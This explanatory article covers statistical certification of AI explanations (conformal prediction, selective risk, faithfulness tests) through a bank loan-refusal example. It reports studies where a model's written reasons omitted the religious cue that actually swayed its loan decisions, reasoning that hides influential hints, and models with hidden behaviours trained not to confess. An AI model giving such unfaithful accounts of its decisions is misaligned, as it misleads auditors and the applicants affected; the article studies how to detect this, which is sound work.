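# Certifying when an individual explanation of model behavior can be trusted

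## What it means to certify an explanation

An explanation of an AI model's behavior is an account of why the model gave a particular output for a particular input. Engineers and auditors need such accounts because no one writes a neural network's decision rules by hand. Its developers specify how it learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Certifying an explanation means attaching a certificate that states a bound on the explanation's error and the assumptions under which the bound holds.

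Two statistical methods seem suited to certifying explanations. Conformal prediction uses scores on past labeled cases to build, for each new case, a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Selective prediction lets a system answer only when a confidence score passes a threshold, and abstain otherwise. Both usually assume that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. Researchers developed both methods for models' answers. It is less clear that they also work for explanations of those answers, partly because an explanation is much harder to mark right or wrong.

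### One refusal, three explanations

Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications. One applicant writes that debt payments take up 43% of her income, that she has run a bakery for six years, and that she keeps the accounts for a local temple. The model refuses the loan. An auditor who must decide whether the refusal was lawful finds three things in the file alongside the decision.

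One is the application with some words highlighted, "43%" and "debt" in a dark shade and "temple" in a very pale one. This is an attribution, which gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. Some attribution methods calculate how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Others delete parts of the input and measure how the output changes.

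The number 0.9 next to the text, under the label "religious minority", is a probe readout. A neural network turns input into output by computing long lists of numbers called activations. To build a probe, researchers run the model on many texts with a known property, record the activations, and train a small classifier to predict the property from them. The readout is the classifier's output for one input. Early probing work looked for grammar. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, gives the example of a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, and a probe that tries to recover each word's part of speech from the model's activations.

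The last item is a sentence from the model: "The applicant's debt-to-income ratio is too high for a loan of this size." This is a self-explanation, a model's own written account of why it gave an answer.

The highlights and the stated reason both point to debt, while the probe indicates that the model encodes the applicant's religion. All three findings could be correct, since a model can encode a fact without using it. It is also possible that religion decided the case and that the highlights and the stated reason are wrong.

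### Convincing and wrong

The auditor cares about faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who believes the reasons printed beside a model's forecast of reoffending. People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary".

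Checking whether people make better decisions with the explanations than without them doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the outputs with nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had no connection to the model's reasoning.

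Real attribution methods have failed in a comparable way. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, which destroys whatever the networks had learned. The highlights from one popular method, Guided Backpropagation, did not change. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using any model. Other methods, including plain gradients, produced different highlights and passed the test. In the loan file, a highlighter that always favors numbers would darken "43%" for any model, including one that had based its decision on the word "temple".

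Probes have a different weakness, which is that they are trained separately from the model. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. Belinkov describes a study in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training data where a property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the model's task. Probes could still learn to read the property from models trained on this data. The 0.9 in the loan file may therefore be correct about what the activations contain but still misleading as an explanation of the refusal.

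The loan example has a close counterpart in self-explanations. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave the model Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications that differed in what they indicated about the applicant's religion. In one pair, a single added sentence turned a rejection into an approval. The model described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when it rejected the application and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved it. Neither answer cited religion. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

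Even with a net shift of that size, debt could have decided many of the applications, and the wording of the reason does not show which ones. The experiment also drew one response per version of each application, so its statistics are stronger evidence that religion influenced the batch as a whole than that it influenced the decision on any one applicant.

### From a method's average to the case in hand

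*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. The paper's method, LIME, makes many altered copies of an input by removing words or patches of an image, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most. The weights in that sum are the explanation. The sum has to match the model only near that input, a requirement the paper calls local fidelity.

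Part of the case for LIME was that average accuracy can mislead. One classifier in the LIME paper sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on a new collection of web pages about the same two subjects.

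Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on models simple enough that anyone could list the features they relied on, at most ten for any input. LIME recovered more than 90% of these features on average across the test cases. But an average of 90% could come from explanations that each miss one feature in ten, or from nine perfect explanations and a tenth that misses every feature. An auditor with the tenth explanation could not tell from the average that it was wrong.

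How often explanations fail also depends on the data. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) reports a test in which LIME explanations alone were used to predict a model's decisions on three credit and loan datasets. They wrongly predicted a positive outcome for 19.78% of the applicants in the model's negative class on one dataset, 15.71% on another and 3.33% on the third. These rates do not identify the applicants for whom the explanation was wrong.

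Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, later wrote in *Anchors* (2018) that explanations of that kind "give no indication of how faithful they are". The paper proposed replacing them with anchors, which are rules with a stated precision that are nearly sufficient for the model's prediction. For a model of loan defaults, one anchor was that a credit score of 649 or less leads to the prediction "bad loan". This means that if we keep the score in that range and redraw the rest of the application from the data, the prediction stays the same at least 95% of the time. The method estimates this percentage from samples, so the claim holds only with high probability, and it depends on how we redraw the rest.

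Two years later, Jacovi and Goldberg argued more generally that every explanation simplifies, so every method will be unfaithful on some inputs, and that continuing to prove this by counterexample achieves little. They thought it would be more useful to be able to say, with some degree of confidence, whether the explanation of a specific decision is faithful.

### Three promises

"Certified at 95%" could mean several things to the auditor, and they differ in what they imply for the applicant.

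The strongest certificate is a proof about this input. It might show that, as long as the debt figure stays at 43%, no change to the rest of the application within a stated range would reverse the refusal. The claim covers only this application, and if the proof is sound, it has no exceptions. The auditor still has to check that the stated range includes the changes that matter, such as removing the temple.

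A weaker guarantee limits the error rate over all explanations. If the bank issues 1,000 explanations under a 5% guarantee, the auditor should expect at most about 50 to be wrong. This guarantee is about the bank's procedure, so it can hold even if the explanation in the baker's file is false.

The remaining kind is an error rate over the explanations that pass a filter. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 explanations are unfaithful. The system scores each one, releases 600 and withholds 400, and 30 of the 600 are unfaithful. The acceptance rate, the share of cases on which the system does not abstain, is 60%. The selective risk, the error rate among accepted cases, is 5%, compared with 20% for all the explanations. The guarantee does not cover the withheld explanations, which include the other 170 unfaithful ones. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes the same arrangement for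 predictions, with a lender's model that passes borderline applications to a human analyst. The acceptance rate and the selective risk have to be reported together, because a filter that released 20 explanations, one of them unfaithful, would also have a selective risk of 5%.

An auditor learns more about an individual explanation from a filter than from an overall rate, because the filter tests that particular explanation, but the assurance it provides is still a rate over the group of explanations that pass.

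### Scores and error rates

Filtering explanations requires a confidence score for each one. Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the scored outputs are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The paper found that the modern networks it tested were often overconfident. For explanations, calibration means that 80 of every 100 with a score of 0.8 are faithful. But calibration alone does not make a score informative. If 80% of all explanations are faithful, a system that gives every explanation a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

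Ranking is separate from calibration, and researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose a probe meant to find harmful refusals scores five refusals. The two harmful ones score 0.9 and 0.4, and the three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The harmful refusal scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless refusal, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. Dividing all five scores by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged but ruin any calibration the scores had.

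AUROC doesn't set a threshold, but a monitor needs one. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the refusals scored 0.9 and 0.6. Its detection rate, the share of harmful cases it flags, is one in two, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is one in three. If the threshold is lowered to 0.25, the probe flags both harmful refusals, but its false-alarm rate rises to two in three.

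The chance that a particular flag is correct depends on how common harmful refusals are, as well as on the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose 10 in 1,000 refusals are harmful, and a monitor detects 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 9 harmful refusals and about 50 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. If harmful refusals were ten times as common, about two-thirds of its flags would be correct.

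### Faithful, stable or true

A certificate must also specify which property it covers, because a bound on one kind of error is easy to mistake for a bound on another. For the loan file, a guarantee of faithfulness would mean that the debt ratio did produce the refusal. A guarantee of stability would mean that the explanation changes little when the input changes slightly, so the highlights would have stayed where they were if the applicant had written "6 years" instead of "six years". A guarantee that the model's answer was correct would mean that the applicant would have failed to repay.

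A stable explanation isn't necessarily faithful to the model. For example, highlights that always fall on the first number in a text are extremely stable but carry no information about the model. A faithful explanation can also be unstable, because if the model treats "6" and "six" differently, the explanation has to change when one is swapped for the other.

An explanation can also be faithful to a model that is wrong. In the 2016 LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. LIME highlighted the snow, which accurately showed the rule the classifier used. Of 27 graduate students who saw the classifier's predictions, 10 trusted it before they saw the explanations and 3 afterwards. A filter that kept only the explanations of correct answers would have discarded the most useful one in that experiment, which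 showed why the classifier mistook a husky in the snow for a wolf.

The confusion is easy to miss with probes, because researchers often train and check them using labels that record a fact about the text. A guarantee that the "religious minority" readout is wrong at most 5% of the time may then only concern whether the applicant belongs to a minority religion, which the auditor could find out without a probe. How much her religion contributed to the refusal is a question of faithfulness. Bounding the error on that question requires a way to score explanations as faithful or unfaithful, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that the available criteria can rank the same explanations differently.

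## How researchers decide whether an explanation was faithful

To calibrate a filter, researchers need a set of explanations already labeled faithful or unfaithful. They produce the labels with substitute tests because they can't check faithfulness directly. A lender can check a forecast about a borrower by waiting to see whether the borrower repays, but no later event shows whether an explanation of a model's loan rejection was faithful. Engineers can record everything the model computed, but the record consists of a vast number of activations, and none of them is marked as the reason for the rejection.

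### Deleting words, keeping words and forecasting effects

The simplest tests change the input and run the model again. Let x be the loan application, s(x) the probability the model gives to refusal, and R the set of highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in that probability when we delete the highlighted words:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

A large drop means that the refusal depended on those words. Sufficiency is the drop when we keep the highlighted words and delete everything else:

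sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Here a small value is better, because it means that the highlighted words are nearly enough to produce the refusal.

Both measures ignore the sizes of the attribution scores once the words are chosen. Infidelity uses the sizes, by treating the attribution as a forecast of what will happen when the input changes. If φ is the list of scores and I is a random change to the input, then

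infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

When the change is a deletion, φ·I is the sum of the deleted words' scores, which is the drop the attribution predicts. The square brackets contain the actual drop. An infidelity of zero means that every prediction was correct.

Suppose the bank's model responds to only three words in the baker's application, and that deleting some of them gives these results:

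| Words kept | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| "43%", "bakery", "temple" | 0.9 |
| "43%", "bakery" | 0.7 |
| "43%", "temple" | 0.6 |
| "bakery", "temple" | 0.5 |
| "temple" | 0.5 |
| "43%" | 0.2 |
| "bakery" | 0.1 |
| none | 0.1 |

Attribution A scores each word by how much the model's output drops when we delete that word from the full application, which gives 0.4 for "43%", 0.3 for "bakery" and 0.2 for "temple". Attribution B scores each word by how much the output rises when we add that word to a blank application, which gives 0.1 for "43%", 0 for "bakery" and 0.4 for "temple". If we highlight only the top word, A highlights "43%" and B highlights "temple".

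A does better on comprehensiveness (0.4 against 0.2), and B does better on sufficiency (0.4 against 0.7). To measure infidelity, suppose we delete one randomly chosen word at a time. A's predictions match every drop, so it scores 0, while B's are off by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so it scores about 0.07. Neither attribution is mistaken, because the debt figure matters most when the rest of the application is present and the temple matters most when everything else is removed. But an auditor who saw only A would probably accept the refusal, and one who saw only B would start a discrimination inquiry.

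### Tests for explanations in words

A written reason may not point to any particular words in the input. Simulatability avoids this problem by asking whether the explanation helps an observer, who may be a person or another model, to predict the model's output y. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, give the usual definition:

simulatability = accuracy in predicting y from x and the explanation − accuracy in predicting y from x alone

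The result depends on the observer, since an explanation can't improve the prediction of someone who can already guess the refusal from the application. An explanation that merely gave away the answer would also score well, regardless of how the model had computed it.

In another common test, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors answer B. If the model switches to B without mentioning the hint in its written reasoning, they count the reasoning as unfaithful. In other tests, they replace the reasoning with dots, or train the model to forget the knowledge behind one of its steps, and check whether the answer changes.

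In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) compared these tests on three small language models. The hint test classified at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. Yet the dots test classified 60% of that same reasoning as faithful in one setting, and for one model the forgetting test did so in at least half of the cases it could be applied to. They argue that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In support, they report that when one model had 16 attempts at each question, it mentioned the professor at least once in close to 90% of cases. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata. Even where the argument holds, it offers limited support for a certificate, because another attempt that mentions the hint does not make the one explanation in the auditor's file complete.

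### Why better measurement will not settle it

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* rebuilds eight criteria for attributions and highlighted passages from three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result in each comparison, and how to combine the results. Comprehensiveness makes one comparison and rewards a large drop in the model's score. Infidelity makes many comparisons, penalizes errors in predicting how the score changes, and averages the penalties. Each rebuilt criterion ranks every pair of explanations exactly as the original does, so the three choices account for all of the disagreement among the criteria. The paper also constructs three attributions for one model and one input, each of which ranks first on exactly one of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The model is well behaved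 in that adding a feature never lowers its score.

Criteria could disagree because people have different ideas of faithfulness, or because the criteria measure the same quantity with different errors. The paper argues for a third reason, that the requirement that explanations be faithful is incomplete. All eight criteria check a claim about the model against its outputs, but a highlighted word does not specify a claim. It can mean that the refusal depended on the word or that the word was enough to cause it. If that is right, more data will not show which criterion is correct, and researchers have to choose one based on what the explanation is for.

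The paper applies this to credit denials. US law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a denial, and those reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored. To select the reasons, researchers at Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile and dividing the difference in score among the factors. Each factor's share is the average change in score from switching it from one profile's value to the other's, taken over every order in which the factors could be switched. According to the paper, a reference close to the approval line better suits the notice's purpose, which is to tell the applicant where the application fell short. The Wells Fargo method allows such a reference, although the researchers' example used a more favorable profile.

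The law is less helpful when factors act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy card use add 4 points to the risk score, but only in combination, while a late payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 of the 4 points to each factor in the combination, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting the card-use figure alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason. If that figure was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. The paper offers no replacement rule, so even in a regulated setting part of the label still depends on judgment.

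Tests of faithfulness often conflict in practice. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) applied two automated tests to the same self-explanations and got conflicting labels for about half of them. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the cutoff, because one test counted only the top quarter of scores in each dataset as faithful. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to do better on one test and then measured their scores on related tests. Scores on another test improved in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on another, which is less than one would expect if the tests measured the same property.

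### Inputs unlike anything in training

Deletion tests can also mislead because a model that learned from complete applications has never seen one with the debt figure missing. Its output may show how it handles damaged text more than how much the debt mattered. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways deletion can mislead with language models. Removing a comma can change the answer. A model may keep predicting a sentiment when no words expressing one remain, or refuse to answer because the text looks strange. Even the same input can produce different answers on different runs, so a single deletion and rerun is a poor basis for labeling an explanation faithful or unfaithful.

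Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build this concern into a definition. They call an attribution faithful only with respect to a stated family of interventions, meaning changes to the input or to the model's internal variables, and a stated tolerance ξ. It must meet two conditions:

- Agreement: for each intervention, the change in the output score that the attribution predicts is within ξ of the change that occurs, or |Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ.
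- Validity: the model's training included, or explicitly prepared it for, inputs and internal states altered in this way.

Gradients can fail on agreement because they describe the effect of a tiny change, while the auditor wants to know the effect of removing a whole word. Deletion tests that replace the word with an arbitrary blank fail on validity.

The family of interventions matters as much as the tolerance. In the loan example, attribution A exactly predicts the effect of deleting any single word, but if we delete "43%" and "bakery" together, it predicts a drop of 0.7 when the actual drop is 0.4.

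Madsen and colleagues change the training to satisfy validity. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns by restoring words hidden behind a mask symbol, so a masked word is a familiar input. Part of its output is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, so agreement is exact for changes to those concepts. The names can still mislead, as when a concept called "sports" also carries information about gender. The approach solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it requires control over at least the last stage of training, which an auditor with a finished model does not have.

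### Building models with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by training or editing a model so that they know the reasons for its outputs in advance. *Pando* (2026) trains language models to follow randomly drawn decision trees, so researchers know exactly which fields matter for each decision. In *A Causal Lens*, Zaman and Srivastava instead edit a model's facts, so that one version treats Berlin as the capital of France and another treats London as the capital. Both versions deny that Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so an explanation that is correct for one is wrong for the other.

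Planted answers can also be used to test faithfulness measures. A good measure should give the fitting reason the higher score, but none of the seven that Zaman and Srivastava examined did significantly better than chance on every task and model. The comparison put measures with yes-or-no results at a disadvantage because it counted ties as failures, and on one of the four tasks the edits often failed the paper's own check. In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) avoided edits by designing tasks in which the output reveals the intermediate steps the model must have computed. They labeled 3,066 pieces of written reasoning this way. Most measures were close to chance, and the highest AUROC was 0.70 for whole explanations and 0.59 for single steps.

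A simpler check, which needs no planted answer, is whether a faithfulness measure scores an explanation made of random parts worse than a real one. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, found that earlier measures for concept-based explanations failed this check.

Results from tests that use planted facts can depend on how the facts were planted. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared 61 small models with hidden behaviors, trained in seven ways, and found that how easily interpretability methods exposed a behavior depended strongly on the training. More realistic training often made the behavior harder to find. *AuditBench* (2026) responds to this kind of problem by varying the training method and by training models not to confess. *Pando* defends its artificial setup by arguing that a method that fails in an easy setting is unlikely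 to succeed in a harder one. That argument is reasonable for failures, but a certificate needs an error rate that also holds for the real explanations it covers. Explanations of planted rules, or of secret words that models have learned to conceal, may not be exchangeable with explanations of real loan refusals.

### How labels move the threshold

On a certificate, "90% faithful" means that 90% pass the test that produced its labels. That percentage can vary with the test. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) used three classifiers to decide whether a model's reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. The classifiers rated 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning faithful.

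The gap was widest for 2,034 cases with sycophantic hints, which appeal to someone's opinion. A combination of text patterns and language-model judges, which mostly looked for a mention of the hint, labeled 56 of them unfaithful. A stricter judge, asked whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, labeled 937 unfaithful. If at most 5% of released explanations may be unfaithful, all 2,034 could be released under the first set of labels, which gives an error rate of 2.8%. Under the second set, the error rate would be 46%.

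Mislabeled examples also shift the threshold of a filter. Suppose a bank has 400 calibration explanations, wants a selective risk of at most 10%, and uses a lenient test that misses half of the unfaithful ones:

| Confidence score | Explanations | Actually unfaithful | Labeled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 100 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 100 | 40 | 20 |

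With correct labels, the bank would set the threshold at 0.7 and accept 300 explanations, of which 30 are unfaithful. With the lenient labels, it can lower the threshold to 0.6, because 35 of the 400 explanations accepted at that threshold, or 8.75%, appear to be unfaithful. In fact, 70 of the 400 are unfaithful, so the actual selective risk is 17.5%.

The opposite mistake, rejecting faithful explanations, makes the filter useless. If a strict test catches every unfaithful explanation but also rejects one in ten faithful ones, about 12 of the 100 explanations in the top band are labeled unfaithful. No threshold in the table then meets the 10% target, so the bank releases nothing.

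A larger calibration set would not correct either error, because the lenient test would still miss half of the unfaithful explanations. If the bank knew the miss rate, it could double the number of unfaithful explanations the test found and recover the right threshold. But to estimate the miss rate, the bank would need a sample of real refusals with trustworthy labels, and it used the test because it had no such sample.

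## Theory: how conformal and selective methods produce a guarantee

Suppose the bank has a calibration set of explanations with labels it can trust. It must still use those labels to support a claim about explanations it has not yet issued. Conformal prediction does this by comparing ranks, and selective prediction does it by counting errors above a threshold. The two guarantees are easy to confuse, but a bank that has one may lack the other.

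### The rank argument

Testing an explanation for faithfulness takes many runs of the model, so the bank might train a small program to predict the result. Suppose the program predicts a score of 0.70 for an explanation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor needs to know how far the measured score could be from 0.70.

Split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002, works this out from cases that the program did not see in training. With 99 calibration explanations and an error level of 10%, the steps are:

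1. Run the full test on each calibration explanation and record the distance between the measured score and the predicted one. This distance is the "conformal score", and a larger one means a worse prediction.
2. Sort the 99 distances from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.15.
3. For each new explanation, report every score within 0.15 of the prediction. If the prediction is 0.70, the range is 0.55 to 0.85.

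The range has a 90% chance of containing the score that the full test would give. If the new explanation and the 99 calibration explanations are exchangeable and no two of their distances are equal, the new explanation's distance, which no one has measured, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 distances. It is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration distance exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100.

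For n calibration cases and an error level α, the threshold is the kth smallest conformal score, where

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

and the coverage is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Ties between scores can only raise it. With fewer than nine cases and a 10% error level, k is larger than n, so the method has to return every possible answer.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case, each with its label, are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁ as exchangeable if, for every reordering σ, the list Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n+1) has the same joint distribution as the original list. Independent draws from a single source and random samples without replacement from a finite archive both meet this condition. The bank would meet it by shuffling a year's refusals, testing the first 99 and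 applying the threshold to the next one. The condition would fail if the bank calibrated on mortgage refusals and then explained credit card refusals, although corrections exist for some such changes.

The bank can also lose the guarantee by reusing the calibration set. Suppose it has two programs for predicting faithfulness, compares them on the 99 calibration explanations and keeps the more accurate one. Because the bank chose that program for its smaller distances on these explanations, those distances tend to be smaller than its distance on a new case. The bank should compare the programs on other data.

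The rank argument needs no assumptions about the program itself. If its predictions were random numbers, coverage would still be 90%, but the ranges would be too wide to be useful. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) states more generally that the guarantee always holds and that the choice of conformal score determines how useful the sets are.

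### What the set contains

The answer doesn't have to be a number, and the set takes a different form for each type of explanation:

| Explanation | What the set contains | What 90% coverage means |
|---|---|---|
| Probe readout | One or more labels, such as "religious minority" and "not a religious minority" | The correct label is in the set for 90% of texts |
| Attribution | A subset of the words in the input | The subset includes every word that mattered in 90% of inputs |
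| Description of a component inside the model | A list of candidate concepts, such as "debt" and "household income" | The right concept is on the list for 90% of components |
| Self-explanation | A range of faithfulness scores | The measured score is in the range for 90% of explanations |

For a probe, a common conformal score is one minus the probability the probe gives the correct label. The set for a new text then includes every label whose probability is high enough. For an attribution, the score could be how far down the ranked list of words we must go to include every word that mattered. If the 90th smallest of these scores is 12, the bank highlights the top 12 words of every application. In a short letter like the baker's, 12 words could be a large part of the text.

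The range for a self-explanation has the same drawback in the simple version above, because it always extends 0.15 on either side of the prediction. A common remedy is to divide each distance by an estimate of the prediction's uncertainty. The ranges are then narrow for easy cases and wide for hard ones, and the rank argument still holds.

### Luck in the calibration set

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new explanations. But the bank will probably calibrate once and use the same threshold for thousands of refusals. If its 99 calibration explanations happen to be easy, the threshold will be too low for as long as the bank uses it.

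The amount of luck involved has an exact formula when the cases are independent draws from one source and the scores have no ties. We can replace each conformal score with its percentile among all the cases the source could produce. The percentiles are then random draws, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the 90th smallest of 99 such draws. Its distribution is Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of

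√(0.9 × 0.1 / 101) ≈ 0.03

About nine in ten calibration sets give coverage between 85% and 94%, and about 6% give less than 85%. With 999 calibration explanations, the standard deviation of coverage falls to about 0.01. More data brings overall coverage closer to 90%, but not the coverage for each individual input, which no method can usefully guarantee without further assumptions.

A bank that wants 95% confidence that its own threshold gives at least 90% coverage can choose a higher threshold. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows how to calculate it from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of errors in a series of independent trials. With 99 cases, the bank should take the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. The probability that coverage is below 90% is then about 2.5%, compared with about 6% for the 94th smallest.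 Vovk also gave a simpler but much cruder formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value. At these settings, that formula would require at least 150 calibration cases.

### Coverage and single answers

An auditor can act on a probe's set only if it contains one label. A set with both "religious minority" and "not a religious minority" is always right but gives no information about the applicant. Coverage of 90% across all sets does not imply that 90% of the one-label sets are correct.

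Suppose the bank runs the probe on 1,000 refusals with 90% coverage, and 700 of the sets contain one label and 300 contain both. About 100 of the 1,000 sets miss the correct label. A set with both labels always includes the correct one, so all the misses are among the 700 single-label sets, which have an error rate of about 100/700, or 14%.

When there are more than two possible answers, as with a list of concepts, sets with several answers can also miss the right one, so 14% is the maximum error rate among the single answers. If a share s of the sets contain a single answer, the error rate among them can be as high as α/s. With 90% coverage and only 200 single answers in 1,000, up to half of the single answers could be wrong.

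If the bank lowers α to compensate, the method has to add answers to some sets to raise coverage. Fewer sets then contain a single answer, so s falls and dividing by it loosens the bound more. Bounding the error rate among the accepted explanations is more direct.

### A bound on selective risk

Selective risk, the error rate among accepted explanations, depends on λ, the lowest confidence score that the filter accepts. Much of the literature on selective prediction calls the acceptance rate "coverage", which is easy to confuse with coverage in conformal prediction.

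Suppose the bank fixed λ in advance, and the filter accepts 300 of 400 calibration explanations, of which 12 are unfaithful. The observed selective risk is 4%, but the true one could be higher if the sample was lucky. To find out how much higher, suppose the true selective risk is b. The probability of seeing 12 or fewer errors in 300 independent cases is

P(at most 12 errors) = Σ C(300, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)³⁰⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to 12

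where C(300, j) is the number of ways to choose which j explanations are wrong. As b increases, this probability falls, and it reaches 5% when b is about 6.4%. The bank can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that its selective risk is at most 6.4%. The confidence refers to the draw of the calibration set. If many banks followed the same procedure with their own samples, at most 5% of them would report a bound below their true selective risk.

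For a bound of 5%, the bank could allow at most 8 errors among the 300, an observed rate of 2.7%. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used this binomial bound to build filters for image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they set a target error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence and calibrated on about 5,000 images. On a separate set of about the same size, the filter accepted 79% of the images, and the classifier misclassified 0.92% of those. An auditor of explanations will rarely have this much calibration data.

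Some targets are out of reach however good the bound is, unless the filter withholds a lot. Let μ be the error rate before filtering. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that when μ is above the target α, a filter that meets the target has to abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all cases. This is what a perfect filter would do, one that withholds only wrong answers and stops when the rest meet the target. For the bank's earlier filter, which withheld 400 of 1,000 explanations to bring the error rate from 20% down to 5%, the minimum is 15.8%, or 158. It withheld 242 more than necessary because it ranked some faithful explanations below unfaithful ones. Recalibrating its confidence scores would not help, since, as Rabanser points out, calibration alone cannot correct a poor ranking.

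### The price of trying several thresholds

The 6.4% bound assumed that the bank chose λ before it looked at the labels. Normally the bank would try several thresholds and keep the one that accepts the most explanations while meeting the target. Each attempt adds to the chance that a bad threshold will pass by luck. With 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass would be 64%.

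The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed failure probability δ by the number of attempts. Geifman and El-Yaniv keep the number of attempts small with a binary search, which halves the range of candidate thresholds at each step. With 400 calibration explanations, the search takes 9 steps, so each test is allowed a failure probability of 5%/9, or about 0.56%. For 12 errors in 300, the upper bound on the error rate then rises from 6.4% to about 7.8%.

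The guarantee weakens more when a method tries every possible threshold. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) filters the claims that AI models make when they describe images. It used 400 calibration prompts and corrected for up to 20,000 thresholds, one for each distinct confidence score. A threshold that met a 10% target on its own could be certified only at 17% after this correction.

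Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The bank orders the thresholds in advance, usually from strictest to most lenient, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. It can certify a bad threshold only if it mistakenly passes the first bad one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 5%. This holds even if the selective risk doesn't rise steadily along the sequence.

This approach can fail because the strictest thresholds accept few cases. If the first one accepts only 20 calibration explanations, the upper bound is about 14% even when all 20 are faithful. A scan with a 10% target would stop there and certify nothing, although later thresholds might have passed. The bank can start at a later threshold if it chooses that threshold without looking at the labels. Kotte's scan, for example, skips thresholds that accept fewer than 20 cases.

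### Errors that come in degrees

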